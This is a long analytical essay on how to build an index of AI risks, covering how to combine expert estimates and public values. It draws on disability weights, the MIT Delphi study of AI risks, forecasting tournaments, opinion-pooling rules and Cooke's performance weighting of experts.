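Health researchers have divided the work like this for decades. The Global Burden of Disease study compares how much healthy life people lose to each disease and injury. For a condition that doesn't kill, researchers multiply the number of people living with it, which epidemiologists can count, by a disability weight, which is a judgment of how bad the condition is, from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). If the weight is 0.2, a thousand people who live with the condition for a year lose a total of 200 years of healthy life.

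In the version published in 1996, a small group of health professionals made that judgment for 483 consequences of 131 diseases and injuries. Supporters of using professionals argued that they knew many conditions and could compare them. Patients know their own condition best, but they can't easily compare it with others. Many also adapt to it and may come to rate it as mild. Critics thought weights that guide public policy should come from the public.

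Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) did this in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*. Interviewers questioned 13,902 randomly selected adults in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 people took part through an open website. Respondents read short, non-clinical descriptions of two imaginary people and said which was healthier. In the household surveys, each description had at most 35 words, and each respondent judged 15 pairs.

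To turn these choices into numbers, the researchers used a probit model, which assumes that every condition has a position on a scale and that people perceive the positions with some random error. The further apart two conditions are, the more respondents agree about them. A 50–50 split means two conditions have the same position, an 84–16 split puts them one unit apart, and a 98–2 split puts them about two units apart. With enough overlapping pairs, the model can place all 220 conditions on one scale, even though nobody judged more than a few of them.

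The pairs can't show where death belongs on that scale, so the researchers asked some web respondents to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness, and used the answers to rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

Old and new weights had a correlation of 0.70, but some individual weights changed a great deal.

| Condition | Weight in the update for 2004 | Weight in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
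| Blindness | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Infertility | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Acute low back pain | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Untreated epilepsy | 0.15 | 0.42 |

The measured burden of a case of blindness therefore fell by two thirds. The researchers had changed the question as well as the respondents, so we can't conclude that the public cares less about blindness than doctors do. They asked who was healthier, whereas the 1996 exercise had not clearly separated health from well-being. This difference matters for blindness because a blind person can be in good health and still find many things in life harder.

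Several of the new weights are hard to believe. A treated spinal cord injury below the neck got 0.047, close to a tension headache at 0.040, and complete hearing loss got 0.033. Salomon and colleagues suspect that the short descriptions left out important effects, such as the anxiety or depression that may come with deafness. Their descriptions of drug dependence, unlike most of the others, named the cause. Opioid dependence got 0.64, slightly above the weight for the lasting effects of a severe brain injury, and the researchers think moral disapproval may have raised it.

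The study is best known for finding that people in very different societies agree. The correlation between each survey and the pooled results was at least 0.9, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, since every survey was part of the pool it was compared with. A direct comparison between the web respondents and those in Tanzania, who had the least schooling, is more convincing and still gave a correlation of 0.89.

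But only web respondents answered the questions about death, and 93% of them had higher education, so the study can't show whether people in different countries make the same trade-off between illness and death. An AI risk index needs that kind of trade-off because it will have to cover both deaths and harms such as mass surveillance. People may also agree less about surveillance than about who is healthier. Paired comparisons are still a good method for the public's part of an index, since people with no schooling could answer them, but compilers shouldn't assume that one country's weights will suit another.

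### The public sets a limit and experts measure the distance

Engineers in older industries already work to numerical risk limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator calls a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million "broadly acceptable". An AI index could use such a limit for each harm and rank the harms by how far each exceeds its limit.

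The limits in those industries came from regulators and experts. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that the public should help set them for AI, because AI systems are moving into work such as emergency response and clinical triage, where no accident record exists and society has never agreed on an acceptable failure rate. It reports that no major jurisdiction has started doing this. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) found that no AI developer explicitly stated the level of risk it would tolerate, and recommended that developers consult the public when they set one. The reviewers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no sign of such consultation in one developer's framework and scored it 0% on this point.

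Researchers at the University of Queensland came closest to making this kind of comparison. In a survey of 933 Australians, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) compared this expectation with expert forecasts and concluded that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, or 30,000 times riskier based on AI experts' forecasts. He likened the danger to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

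The article doesn't show the calculation, but its figures are enough to reconstruct it. It puts deaths in commercial aviation at about 150 a year. Multiplying that by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year, or about 1,640 a day, which would indeed fill five large airliners. So the ratio compares yearly deaths worldwide.

The 600,000 probably comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the Forecasting Research Institute, the median "superforecaster" (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year span by 2100, and a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction. The AI experts' medians were 12% and 3%. If a catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of eight billion people and extinction kills all of them, then the superforecasters' expected deaths are

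(2.13% × 10% + 0.38%) × 8 billion ≈ 47 million.

Spread over 75 years, that is about 630,000 a year, or 4,200 times the aviation figure. The experts' forecasts give 29,900 times. Both are so close to the published ratios that Noetel's team very likely did something similar. (The sum counts extinction twice, as a catastrophe too, but correcting this only lowers the first ratio to about 3,900.)

Each step in this calculation involves a choice. The table shows what happens to the superforecasters' ratio when one of them changes.

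| Choice | Ratio |
|---|---|
| As reconstructed | 4,200 |
| Aviation deaths: average for 2021–2025 (198) | 3,200 |
| Aviation deaths: 2025 (394) | 1,600 |
| Only the 16 superforecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts | 1,900 |
| Yearly risk to one person who takes ten flights a year | 240 |
| Forecasts for the years to 2030 | 70 |

The aviation deaths come from IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, and show how much one or two crashes can change the base. The row for a single flyer uses Noetel's own figure of a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight. The last row matters most because the article says Australians "currently" face the danger. In 2022 the superforecasters thought catastrophe before 2030 was very unlikely and placed nearly all the risk later in the century. The AI experts were much more worried about the near term, and their ratio for the period to 2030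 would be about 3,700.

About two thirds of the superforecasters' expected deaths come from the 0.38% chance of extinction. The forecasters' proven record, which Noetel cites, covers short-term questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's later check on the same tournament, found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. The forecasts were also three years older than the survey. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the survey's technical report to November 2025.

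None of these changes brings the ratio close to 1. The forecasts therefore imply that AI falls well short of airline safety, but the figure of 4,000 is much less well supported than that conclusion.

The public's side of the comparison has a different weakness. People who want AI to be as safe as flying probably mean that it should be very safe, and few will have had 150 deaths a year in mind. In the same survey, half said they would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. But if a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, a 1% risk of it by 2100 means about 107,000 expected deaths a year, about 700 times the aviation figure, so anyone who would accept that trade tolerates far more than airline risk.

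People can reasonably hold both views, since the second question offers them a very large benefit in return. A limit that the public sets without hearing about benefits therefore applies only to that question. A survey might work better with two thresholds, like the British nuclear regulator's, than with one. Respondents could state a level of risk they would never accept and a level they wouldn't worry about, leaving the range between them open to argument about benefits.

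### Who chooses the harms

An index can't rank a harm that isn't on its list. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue that lists of AI risks are never neutral, because the institutions that write them have their own purposes and incentives. A company's list, for instance, tends to favour risks that technical safeguards can reduce and to sideline questions of rights and compensation.

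Even a careful list of harms can leave out what people care about most. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts reported incidents into 13 types of harm and rates the severity of each incident. Ten of the types come from an earlier list by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the tracker adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation. Because it rates single incidents, it leaves out harms that build up across many events, and it gives job loss as an example. That limit is sensible for a database of incidents, but jobs were the concern on which experts and the public differed most in the Pew Research Center surveys. An index that borrowed the list would therefore leave out their largest disagreement.

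One remedy is to let the public choose. In *ECHO* (2025), a method for anticipating the harms of biased AI systems, crowd workers read a short case and pick up to two types of harm that could result. A type is kept if at least half of the workers pick it, and if none reaches half, the most popular one is kept. But the workers choose from the researchers' list, so they can't add a type that is missing. Majority rule also makes harms that affect only a few people less likely to be kept, because those who would recognise such a harm from experience are usually outnumbered.

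The public can also overlook risks. In the 1980s Americans ranked global warming last among the environmental problems that the EPA compared, so an index built only from the public's nominations might have omitted it. The safest course is to let each group nominate harms in its own words, keep any harm that a reasonable number of people in either group nominate, and have experts split the vague ones into specific outcomes. Compilers should publish the nominations they rejected so that others can check the list.

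### Values inside expert estimates

Experts often can't report facts without adding values, though all of these divisions assume they can, and sometimes the compilers add the values for them. In an Australian study, experts judged the consequences of bad actors using advanced AI to gain dangerous capabilities, such as help with building bioweapons. *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*, in Journal of Cyber Policy, reports that the experts rated these consequences "severe", which meant 200 to 1,000 Australian deaths a year or $2 billion to $20 billion in economic harm.

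The levels are clear, but they also put a dollar value on a life. Equating 200 deaths with $2 billion implies $10 million per death, and the figure is $20 million at the top of the range. An expert who ticks "severe" applies that exchange rate even if they disagree with it. If deaths and money had separate scales, experts could estimate each and the public could weigh one against the other.

Other values are harder to remove. An expert who isn't sure whether a harm has a 1% or a 10% chance may report the higher figure because missing a disaster seems worse than raising a false alarm. Experts also have to choose a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that many organisations now estimate marginal risk, the increase over a baseline, and that they choose different baselines. A new model may add almost nothing to the risk from models already available, while the total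 risk keeps growing with every release. If the public sets a limit on total risk and experts report marginal risk, the index will make almost every model look safe.

### Averages that reject what everybody supports

Keeping beliefs and values apart also creates a mathematical problem. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered a group that forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values, then picks the action with the highest expected value. They required that the group adopt any belief all its members share, and that it never choose an action when everyone prefers another. They proved that only a dictatorial rule for beliefs, which makes one person's probabilities the group's, can meet all these conditions.

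Suppose a school is considering an AI tutor, and let S be the outcome that the school needs fewer teachers after adopting it. A taxpayer gives S a probability of 0.9 and values the tutor at +1 if S happens, because it saves money, and at −5 if it doesn't. A teacher gives S a probability of 0.1 and values the tutor at −5 if S happens and at +1 if it doesn't. Both value doing nothing at 0.

- The taxpayer expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = +0.4.
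- The teacher expects 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 1 = +0.4.
- The averages are a probability of 0.5 and a value of −2 in either case, so the group expects −2.

Both want the tutor, but anyone deciding by the averages would reject it. Changing the probability of S wouldn't help, because the averaged value is −2 whether or not S happens.

A risk index can go wrong in the same way. In another invented case, two raters both give harm B a likelihood of 30% and a severity of 5, so its expected severity is 1.5. One rater gives harm A a likelihood of 80% and a severity of 1, for an expected severity of 0.8. The other gives it 10% and 10, for an expected severity of 1.0. Both raters therefore rank B above A. But multiplying A's average likelihood of 45% by its average severity of 5.5 gives about 2.5, which puts A well above B.

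Multiplying the average likelihood rating by the average severity rating gives the same result as averaging each rater's own product only if the two ratings are uncorrelated across raters. If raters who find a risk more likely also tend to find it milder, the correlation is negative and the index overstates the harm.

The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called agreement like that between the taxpayer and the teacher "spurious unanimity". They support the tutor for opposite reasons, and at least one of them is badly wrong about the school's staffing. If they settled on a probability, at least one would change their mind, so a group has little reason to follow their agreement. In 2004, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler formalized this by requiring the group to follow its members' shared preferences only where the members also agree on the relevant probabilities. Under this weaker condition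 the impossibility disappears, and the group's beliefs and values must both be weighted averages of its members'.

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also requires the group to revise its beliefs correctly when it gets new evidence. Dietrich finds that the group must then average values in the ordinary way but combine probabilities with a geometric average, which multiplies them. The result for the school is still 0.5 and −2.

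Mongin's reply works well for the school, where the facts will be known within a few years. It works less well for an AI catastrophe that may never happen, because experts who disagree about it may have no evidence that would lead them to agree. The raters may also disagree about harms A and B only because the items are vaguely worded. If item A reads only "AI-enabled fraud", one rater may picture small scams, which are common, and the other the collapse of a bank, which is rare. Both could be right about the event they have in mind, and a more specific item would remove the disagreement.

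### Wording the items

A good question asks about one harm. The extinction question that the Harvard team adapted combines human extinction with a permanent loss of power, so respondents who think the second is much more likely than the first can't say so. The 2022 tournament did better by asking separately about two outcomes with numerical thresholds: more than 10% of humans dying within five years, and the world population falling below 5,000.

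Each item should also name one period and one population. The period should preferably have dates, because "within ten years" covers a later period each time somebody repeats the survey. Without a named population, respondents asked "How harmful would this be?" have to choose between themselves, their country and the world, as they may have done when Brauner and colleagues asked Germans about personal risk and harm to society. An item that meets these conditions might read: "How likely is it that, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, criminals using AI-cloned voices steal more than $1 billion in total from people living in Australia?"

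Severity levels need to describe outcomes that respondents could recognise if they saw them, with separate scales for deaths, money and other losses. Likelihood needs a format that can distinguish between small probabilities. If the lowest box is "0–10%", an expert who puts the chance at 1 in 10 will tick the same box as one who puts it at 1 in a million. The item should also state which safeguards to assume, since one rater may imagine today's laws and another a world without any. The word "unimpeded" in the Harvard question may have been enough to make some people imagine a world without laws instead of one with today's.

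Compilers have to decide whether to mention AI when they ask the public to weigh kinds of harm. The drug-dependence descriptions suggest that naming a cause can change how bad people think a condition is. That is a reason to describe only the outcome, such as a family losing its savings. But people may reasonably think it worse to lose their savings to a system that a company released without testing than to a bad investment, and their answers couldn't reflect that if the description left out the cause. Giving each version to half the sample would show how much the cause matters to people.

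Before the survey starts, a few experts and a few members of the public should read every item and explain in their own words what they think it means. Salomon and colleagues did this at each survey site, and checked translations for changes in meaning by having them translated back into English. For an AI index, this step would be most useful for finding items that engineers and everyone else understand differently, because in the survey results those differences would look just like disagreement between experts and the public.

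## Collecting and pooling expert ratings

After choosing their items, compilers need to find experts, collect estimates and combine a few hundred answers into one number per harm. The fullest example for AI so far is the MIT Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. On average, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. How alarming that is depends on who the experts were, how the study defined "catastrophe" and how the team combined the answers.

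### Who gets onto the panel

To qualify, people needed either two years in a relevant role, such as one at an AI laboratory, a government AI agency or a think tank, or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Rules like these are better than a compiler's own sense of who is distinguished because outsiders can check them. But they select people who work on AI risk, and someone who thinks the subject is overblown is unlikely to have spent two years on it.

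The team invited 826 people by email or on a colleague's nomination, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other members, about 109 or two fifths of the panel, came through targeted outreach or put themselves forward on a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

Suppose half of the invited experts put a risk at 30% and the other half put it at 5%, for a true average of 17.5%. If 30% of the more worried half reply and only 10% of the others do, the response rate is 20%, as in this study. But three quarters of the panel then come from the more worried half, and the panel's average is almost 24%. Sending more invitations wouldn't help, because the new replies would have the same imbalance, but asking those who decline one short question about how worried they are would.

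Members then chose which of the 24 risks they knew enough about to rate. On average, each claimed expertise in more than eight. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This rule keeps out some uninformed guesses, but it also means that different people rated different risks. If specialists in cyberattacks are more pessimistic in general than specialists in discrimination, cyberattacks will rank higher for that reason alone. Compilers could detect this by having every member rate the same two or three risks in addition to their own.

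### A hundred points over five levels

For each risk, members spread 100 percentage points over five severity levels. The team defined these levels for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
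| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Someone who expects substantial harm but sees a 15% chance of catastrophe can record both. If the survey had asked for a single level, that person would have recorded only "substantial".

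Asking for a whole distribution can also improve the central estimate. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' middle estimates was 533, probably because a few very high guesses pulled it up. When the researchers instead averaged the experts' full probability distributions, the median of the combined distribution was close to 200. Each expert contributed only a forty-eighth of the total probability, however high their guess.

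Members of the Delphi panel filled in the distribution for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The team kept the second description short because it feared that a figure such as a share of GDP would anchor people's answers. As a result, one member may have imagined a licensing regime and another a voluntary code.

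### Letting members change their minds

In a Delphi study, members answer separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published the method in 1963. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and sharing reasons can reveal that two people read an item differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies from 2014 to 2024 on the future of AI.

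Saeri and colleagues showed members histograms of the ratings together with the written comments. Of the 272 members, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Two details of the procedure may have affected how members revised their ratings. The survey form already contained each member's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easier to leave them unchanged. An AI-written summary also appeared above the comments. Members could open the comments themselves, but busy people tend to read the summary instead, so its emphasis may have influenced their revisions.

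Other teams let experts talk to one another. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a variant of Delphi called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first make private estimates with written reasons, then discuss where they differ, then estimate again in private. They don't have to agree or change their estimates. To curb overconfidence, experts give the lowest plausible value first, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally how sure they are that the truth lies in the range. Discussion lets experts question one another, which is hard to do through written comments, but it weakens the protection against deference.

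With either method, the answers usually move closer together, but that alone doesn't make them more accurate. People may have learned something, or they may just dislike standing out. Compilers should publish the first-round ratings beside the final ones, so readers can see how much the experts agreed before they saw each other's answers.

### What the panel concluded

The team scored the levels from 1 to 5 and ranked the risks by average severity. These are the top five, with the average probability of catastrophe by 2030.

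| Risk | Average severity | Catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophe with mitigations | Members claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 80 |
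| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% | 71 |

The order within this group means very little, because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth and the intervals for catastrophe overlap widely. The intervals measure only how much the average might have changed if the team had drawn different but similar experts, not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth.

Average severity also treats each step between levels as equal, although a catastrophe can be thousands of times worse than substantial harm. A risk with a 60% chance of severe harm and a 40% chance of substantial harm scores 3.6. A risk with a 20% chance of catastrophe, a 20% chance of severe harm, and a 30% chance each of substantial and minor harm scores only 3.3. Anyone who cares mostly about the worst outcomes would do better to rank risks by the catastrophe column.

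With pragmatic mitigations, every risk was rated lower, but five stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were at 12%. Inequality and unemployment was at 11%, as was power centralisation. Environmental harm had the fewest raters, at 34. If they disagreed about as much as the raters of false information did, the margin of error for environmental harm is around seven points either way, so its figure may not really be above 10%.

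It would also be wrong to combine the 18 risks into one probability. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because the outcomes are probably correlated and the panel never estimated their joint probability. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps make a bioweapon would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states, isn't the kind of outcome an index of harms needs. Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*.

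The team also asked all 272 members to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, came 8th on this question but only 20th by severity. Part of the difference may come from who answered, because only the 111 members who claimed expertise in overreliance could rate its severity. The questions also differ, since people can reasonably worry about something that already affects many users without expecting it to kill a million of them. The same panel will therefore produce different rankings depending on whether a compiler asks what worries them or how bad things could get.

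### A million deaths or a hundred billion dollars

Under the team's definitions, a financial loss of $100 billion is enough to count as "catastrophic", although the word suggests mass death. That loss is roughly a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. Equating it with a million deaths puts the price of a death at $100,000, a hundredth of the lowest figure implied by the Australian scale described earlier.

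This affects risks that few people would call catastrophic. One member wrote that losses from biased AI decisions would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year, which adds up to $100 billion over five years. The team first set the threshold at $10 billion and raised it after six experts tried out the survey, because some AI-related damage already exceeded that amount. The change left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

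Separate scales for each kind of harm would avoid most of this, but with 24 risks, two scenarios and ten kinds of harm, each expert could have to estimate up to 480 distributions. A shorter list of risks, with separate scales only for deaths and money, seems a sensible compromise.

The definition also makes the results hard to compare with those of forecasting tournaments. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities, 21.5%, is at least sixty times higher. But the tournaments counted only events that kill about 800 million people, so someone could consistently believe both figures. No group answered both questions, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the definition and how much to the people.

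### Mean, median or geometric mean

Statisticians call a rule for merging several people's probabilities an opinion pool. The Delphi team took the plain mean, which for n experts with probabilities p₁ to pₙ is

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The median is the middle answer when the answers stand in order. The geometric mean of odds first turns each probability into odds, o = p / (1 − p), then multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back:

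O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), pooled probability = O / (1 + O)

If two experts give probabilities of 1% and 30%, their odds are 1/99 and 3/7. The product of the odds is 0.0043, and its square root, the geometric mean, is 0.066. Converting that back to a probability gives a pooled estimate of about 6%, compared with 15.5% for the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities.

| Experts' answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
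|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 30% | 15.5% | 15.5% | 6.2% |
| 1%, 2% and 30% | 11.0% | 2.0% | 4.3% |
| 0.01% and 30% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 0.65% |

In the last row, one expert has become a hundred times more confident that the harm won't happen. The mean hardly changes, while the geometric mean falls by nine tenths. That fall is appropriate if the expert has found a good reason why the harm can't occur, but if they are merely overconfident, one person's rating has hidden a serious risk.

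*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean. If two experts give 1% and 30%, and one of them is right but you can't tell which, you have a 50% chance of facing a 30% risk, so you should plan for about 15%. The essay also shows that the geometric mean of odds can give incoherent results. Suppose three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and each gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Pooling the odds separately gives 32.5% for each outcome, which adds up to only 97.5%. Compilers can rescale the figures, but then the pooled probability of an outcome depends on which other outcomes the survey listed.

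A reply to the essay gives a counterexample. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth person puts it at one in ten. The mean is 1%, which would make the ticket a bargain.

Most of the evidence suggests that the alternatives to the mean are more accurate. Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared pooling rules on 1,300 people's forecasts about 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compares medians and means using the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened, where lower is better. The median and mean scored about the same for superforecasters (0.1110 and 0.1123), but the median was clearly better for a survey of the general public (0.1450 against 0.1586). The public presumably gave more outlying answers, which shift the mean more than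 the median.

These tests used questions that resolved fairly soon and had many ordinary answers. Experts who rate AI catastrophes often give probabilities close to zero, where the rules differ most. In a survey like the Delphi study, a member can also put no points on "catastrophic", and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Compilers would have to replace zeros with some small number, and the pooled result depends heavily on which one they choose. If half of a panel answers 40% and the other half 0%, replacing the zeros with 0.5% gives a pooled probability of 5.5%, while replacing them with 0.01% gives 0.8%.

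The mean seems the best default for an index of severe harms, because expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, and a substantial chance that the worried experts are right should count. Compilers should print the median beside it. For dangerous capabilities, the width of the interval implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 26 points around an average of 21.5%. Since nobody can answer below zero, a minority of very high answers must have raised the average, and the median was probably a good deal lower. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can check the median.

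Averages of open-ended quantities, such as the number of deaths or the size of a loss, can also be unstable. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds many extreme errors in experts' single-number forecasts and uses simulations to show that averages of such forecasts may never stabilize as the panel grows. Probabilities are safer in this respect because they can't exceed 100%.

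### Weighting experts by their record

So far every expert has counted equally. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who perform better on test questions. These "seed" questions, such as the salmonella question, come from the experts' own field, and the compilers know the answers or soon will. As *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* explains, experts are not expected to know the answers, but a good expert's ranges should contain them most of the time.

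For each seed question, an expert gives a value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a value with a 5% chance of falling short of the truth. The compilers then compute two scores. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Information measures how narrow the ranges are. The weight is

weight ∝ accuracy × information, or zero if accuracy is below a threshold

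Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions, giving ranges that should contain the true value nine times in ten. For the first expert, one true value falls below the range, four fall in the lower half, five in the upper half and none above. This is close to the expected split, so the accuracy score is 0.68. For the second expert, three true values fall below the range, two in each half and three above. Six of the ten are outside the ranges, so the score is 0.002. The second expert's ranges would need to be nearly 400 times as informative as the first's to get the same weight, which is impossible in practice.

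Early evidence for the method was partly circular. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 early studies, but that the researchers measured success with Cooke's own scores, on the same questions they had used to set the weights. When Clemen left out one question at a time and predicted it from the others, the method did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke objects that this test is biased against his method, since leaving out a question lowers the weight of the experts who answered it well.

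Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, instead used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues extended the test in 2020. This is good evidence, though it relies on Cooke's own measure of success. The gain came from narrower ranges. On new questions, the performance-weighted pool had slightly lower statistical accuracy than the equal-weight pool (0.43 against 0.54).

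Performance weighting has a more modest advantage on a measure that is independent of Cooke's scores. Averaging experts' middle estimates produced errors 1.46 times as large as taking the median of their equally weighted distributions, and 1.65 times as large as taking the median of the performance-weighted ones. Most of the improvement therefore comes from asking experts for ranges and pooling the distributions, which any compiler can do without seed questions.

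Performance weighting also tends to give most of the weight to very few people. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 seed questions before estimating patients' risk of death. Two surgical residents, who are still in training, received 93% of the weight. The pooled risks ranged from 12% to 51%, compared with 21% to 63% under equal weights. The residents may have been the best judges, as Cooke writes in *Resources* that good forecasting is not associated with citations or status. But *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites critics who think ten seed questions are too few to show whether an expert is calibrated, and who calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments.

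Cooke's Classical Model may be safer to use without the step that chooses a threshold to maximise the method's own score. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulates panels of eight experts with 20 seed questions. With that step, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and forecasts on new questions improved little or not at all. Without it, errors were 13% to 19% lower than with equal weights.

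The main difficulty for AI harms is finding seed questions that resemble the harm. Fraud losses next year or the number of reported incidents would work for harms that already occur. An engineered pandemic has no such record, and an expert who predicts fraud well may know nothing about pandemics. One remedy, taken from nuclear engineering, is to break the harm into steps. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe how the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke an accident into smaller failures, estimated each one and combined the estimates. Some steps towards an AI catastrophe can be tested within months, such as whether a model can complete a given stage of a cyberattack. Jackson, Raman and colleagues also point out that this approach assumes engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which is much harder for general-purpose AI.

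A panel that meets repeatedly would build up its own track record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) surveys experts, superforecasters and the general public every month, so some of its questions resolve while the panel is still running.

### Specialists against skilled forecasters

If seed questions are scarce, compilers could recruit superforecasters, people who have already shown that they forecast well. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, whose estimates the aviation comparison probably used, compared superforecasters with specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons and climate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. The two groups discussed their reasons for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments,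 but neither changed the other's views much. Rounds of revision can clear up misunderstandings, but misunderstandings evidently don't explain all of the disagreement about AI catastrophe.

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of participants. This is some of the best evidence that experts can estimate probabilities better than lay people, which earlier comparisons had not clearly shown. The median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate still, by about one standard deviation. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rule of predicting no change.

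The specialists did better than the superforecasters on AI. Across four questions about AI benchmarks and contests, they had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and specialists had given it 8.6%.

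The climate questions give some reason for caution about concluding that the specialists are also right about catastrophe. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Specialists were also further off on the price of green hydrogen. They were closer than the superforecasters in only one of the two fields but expected faster change in both, perhaps because people who devote their careers to a technology expect more of it.

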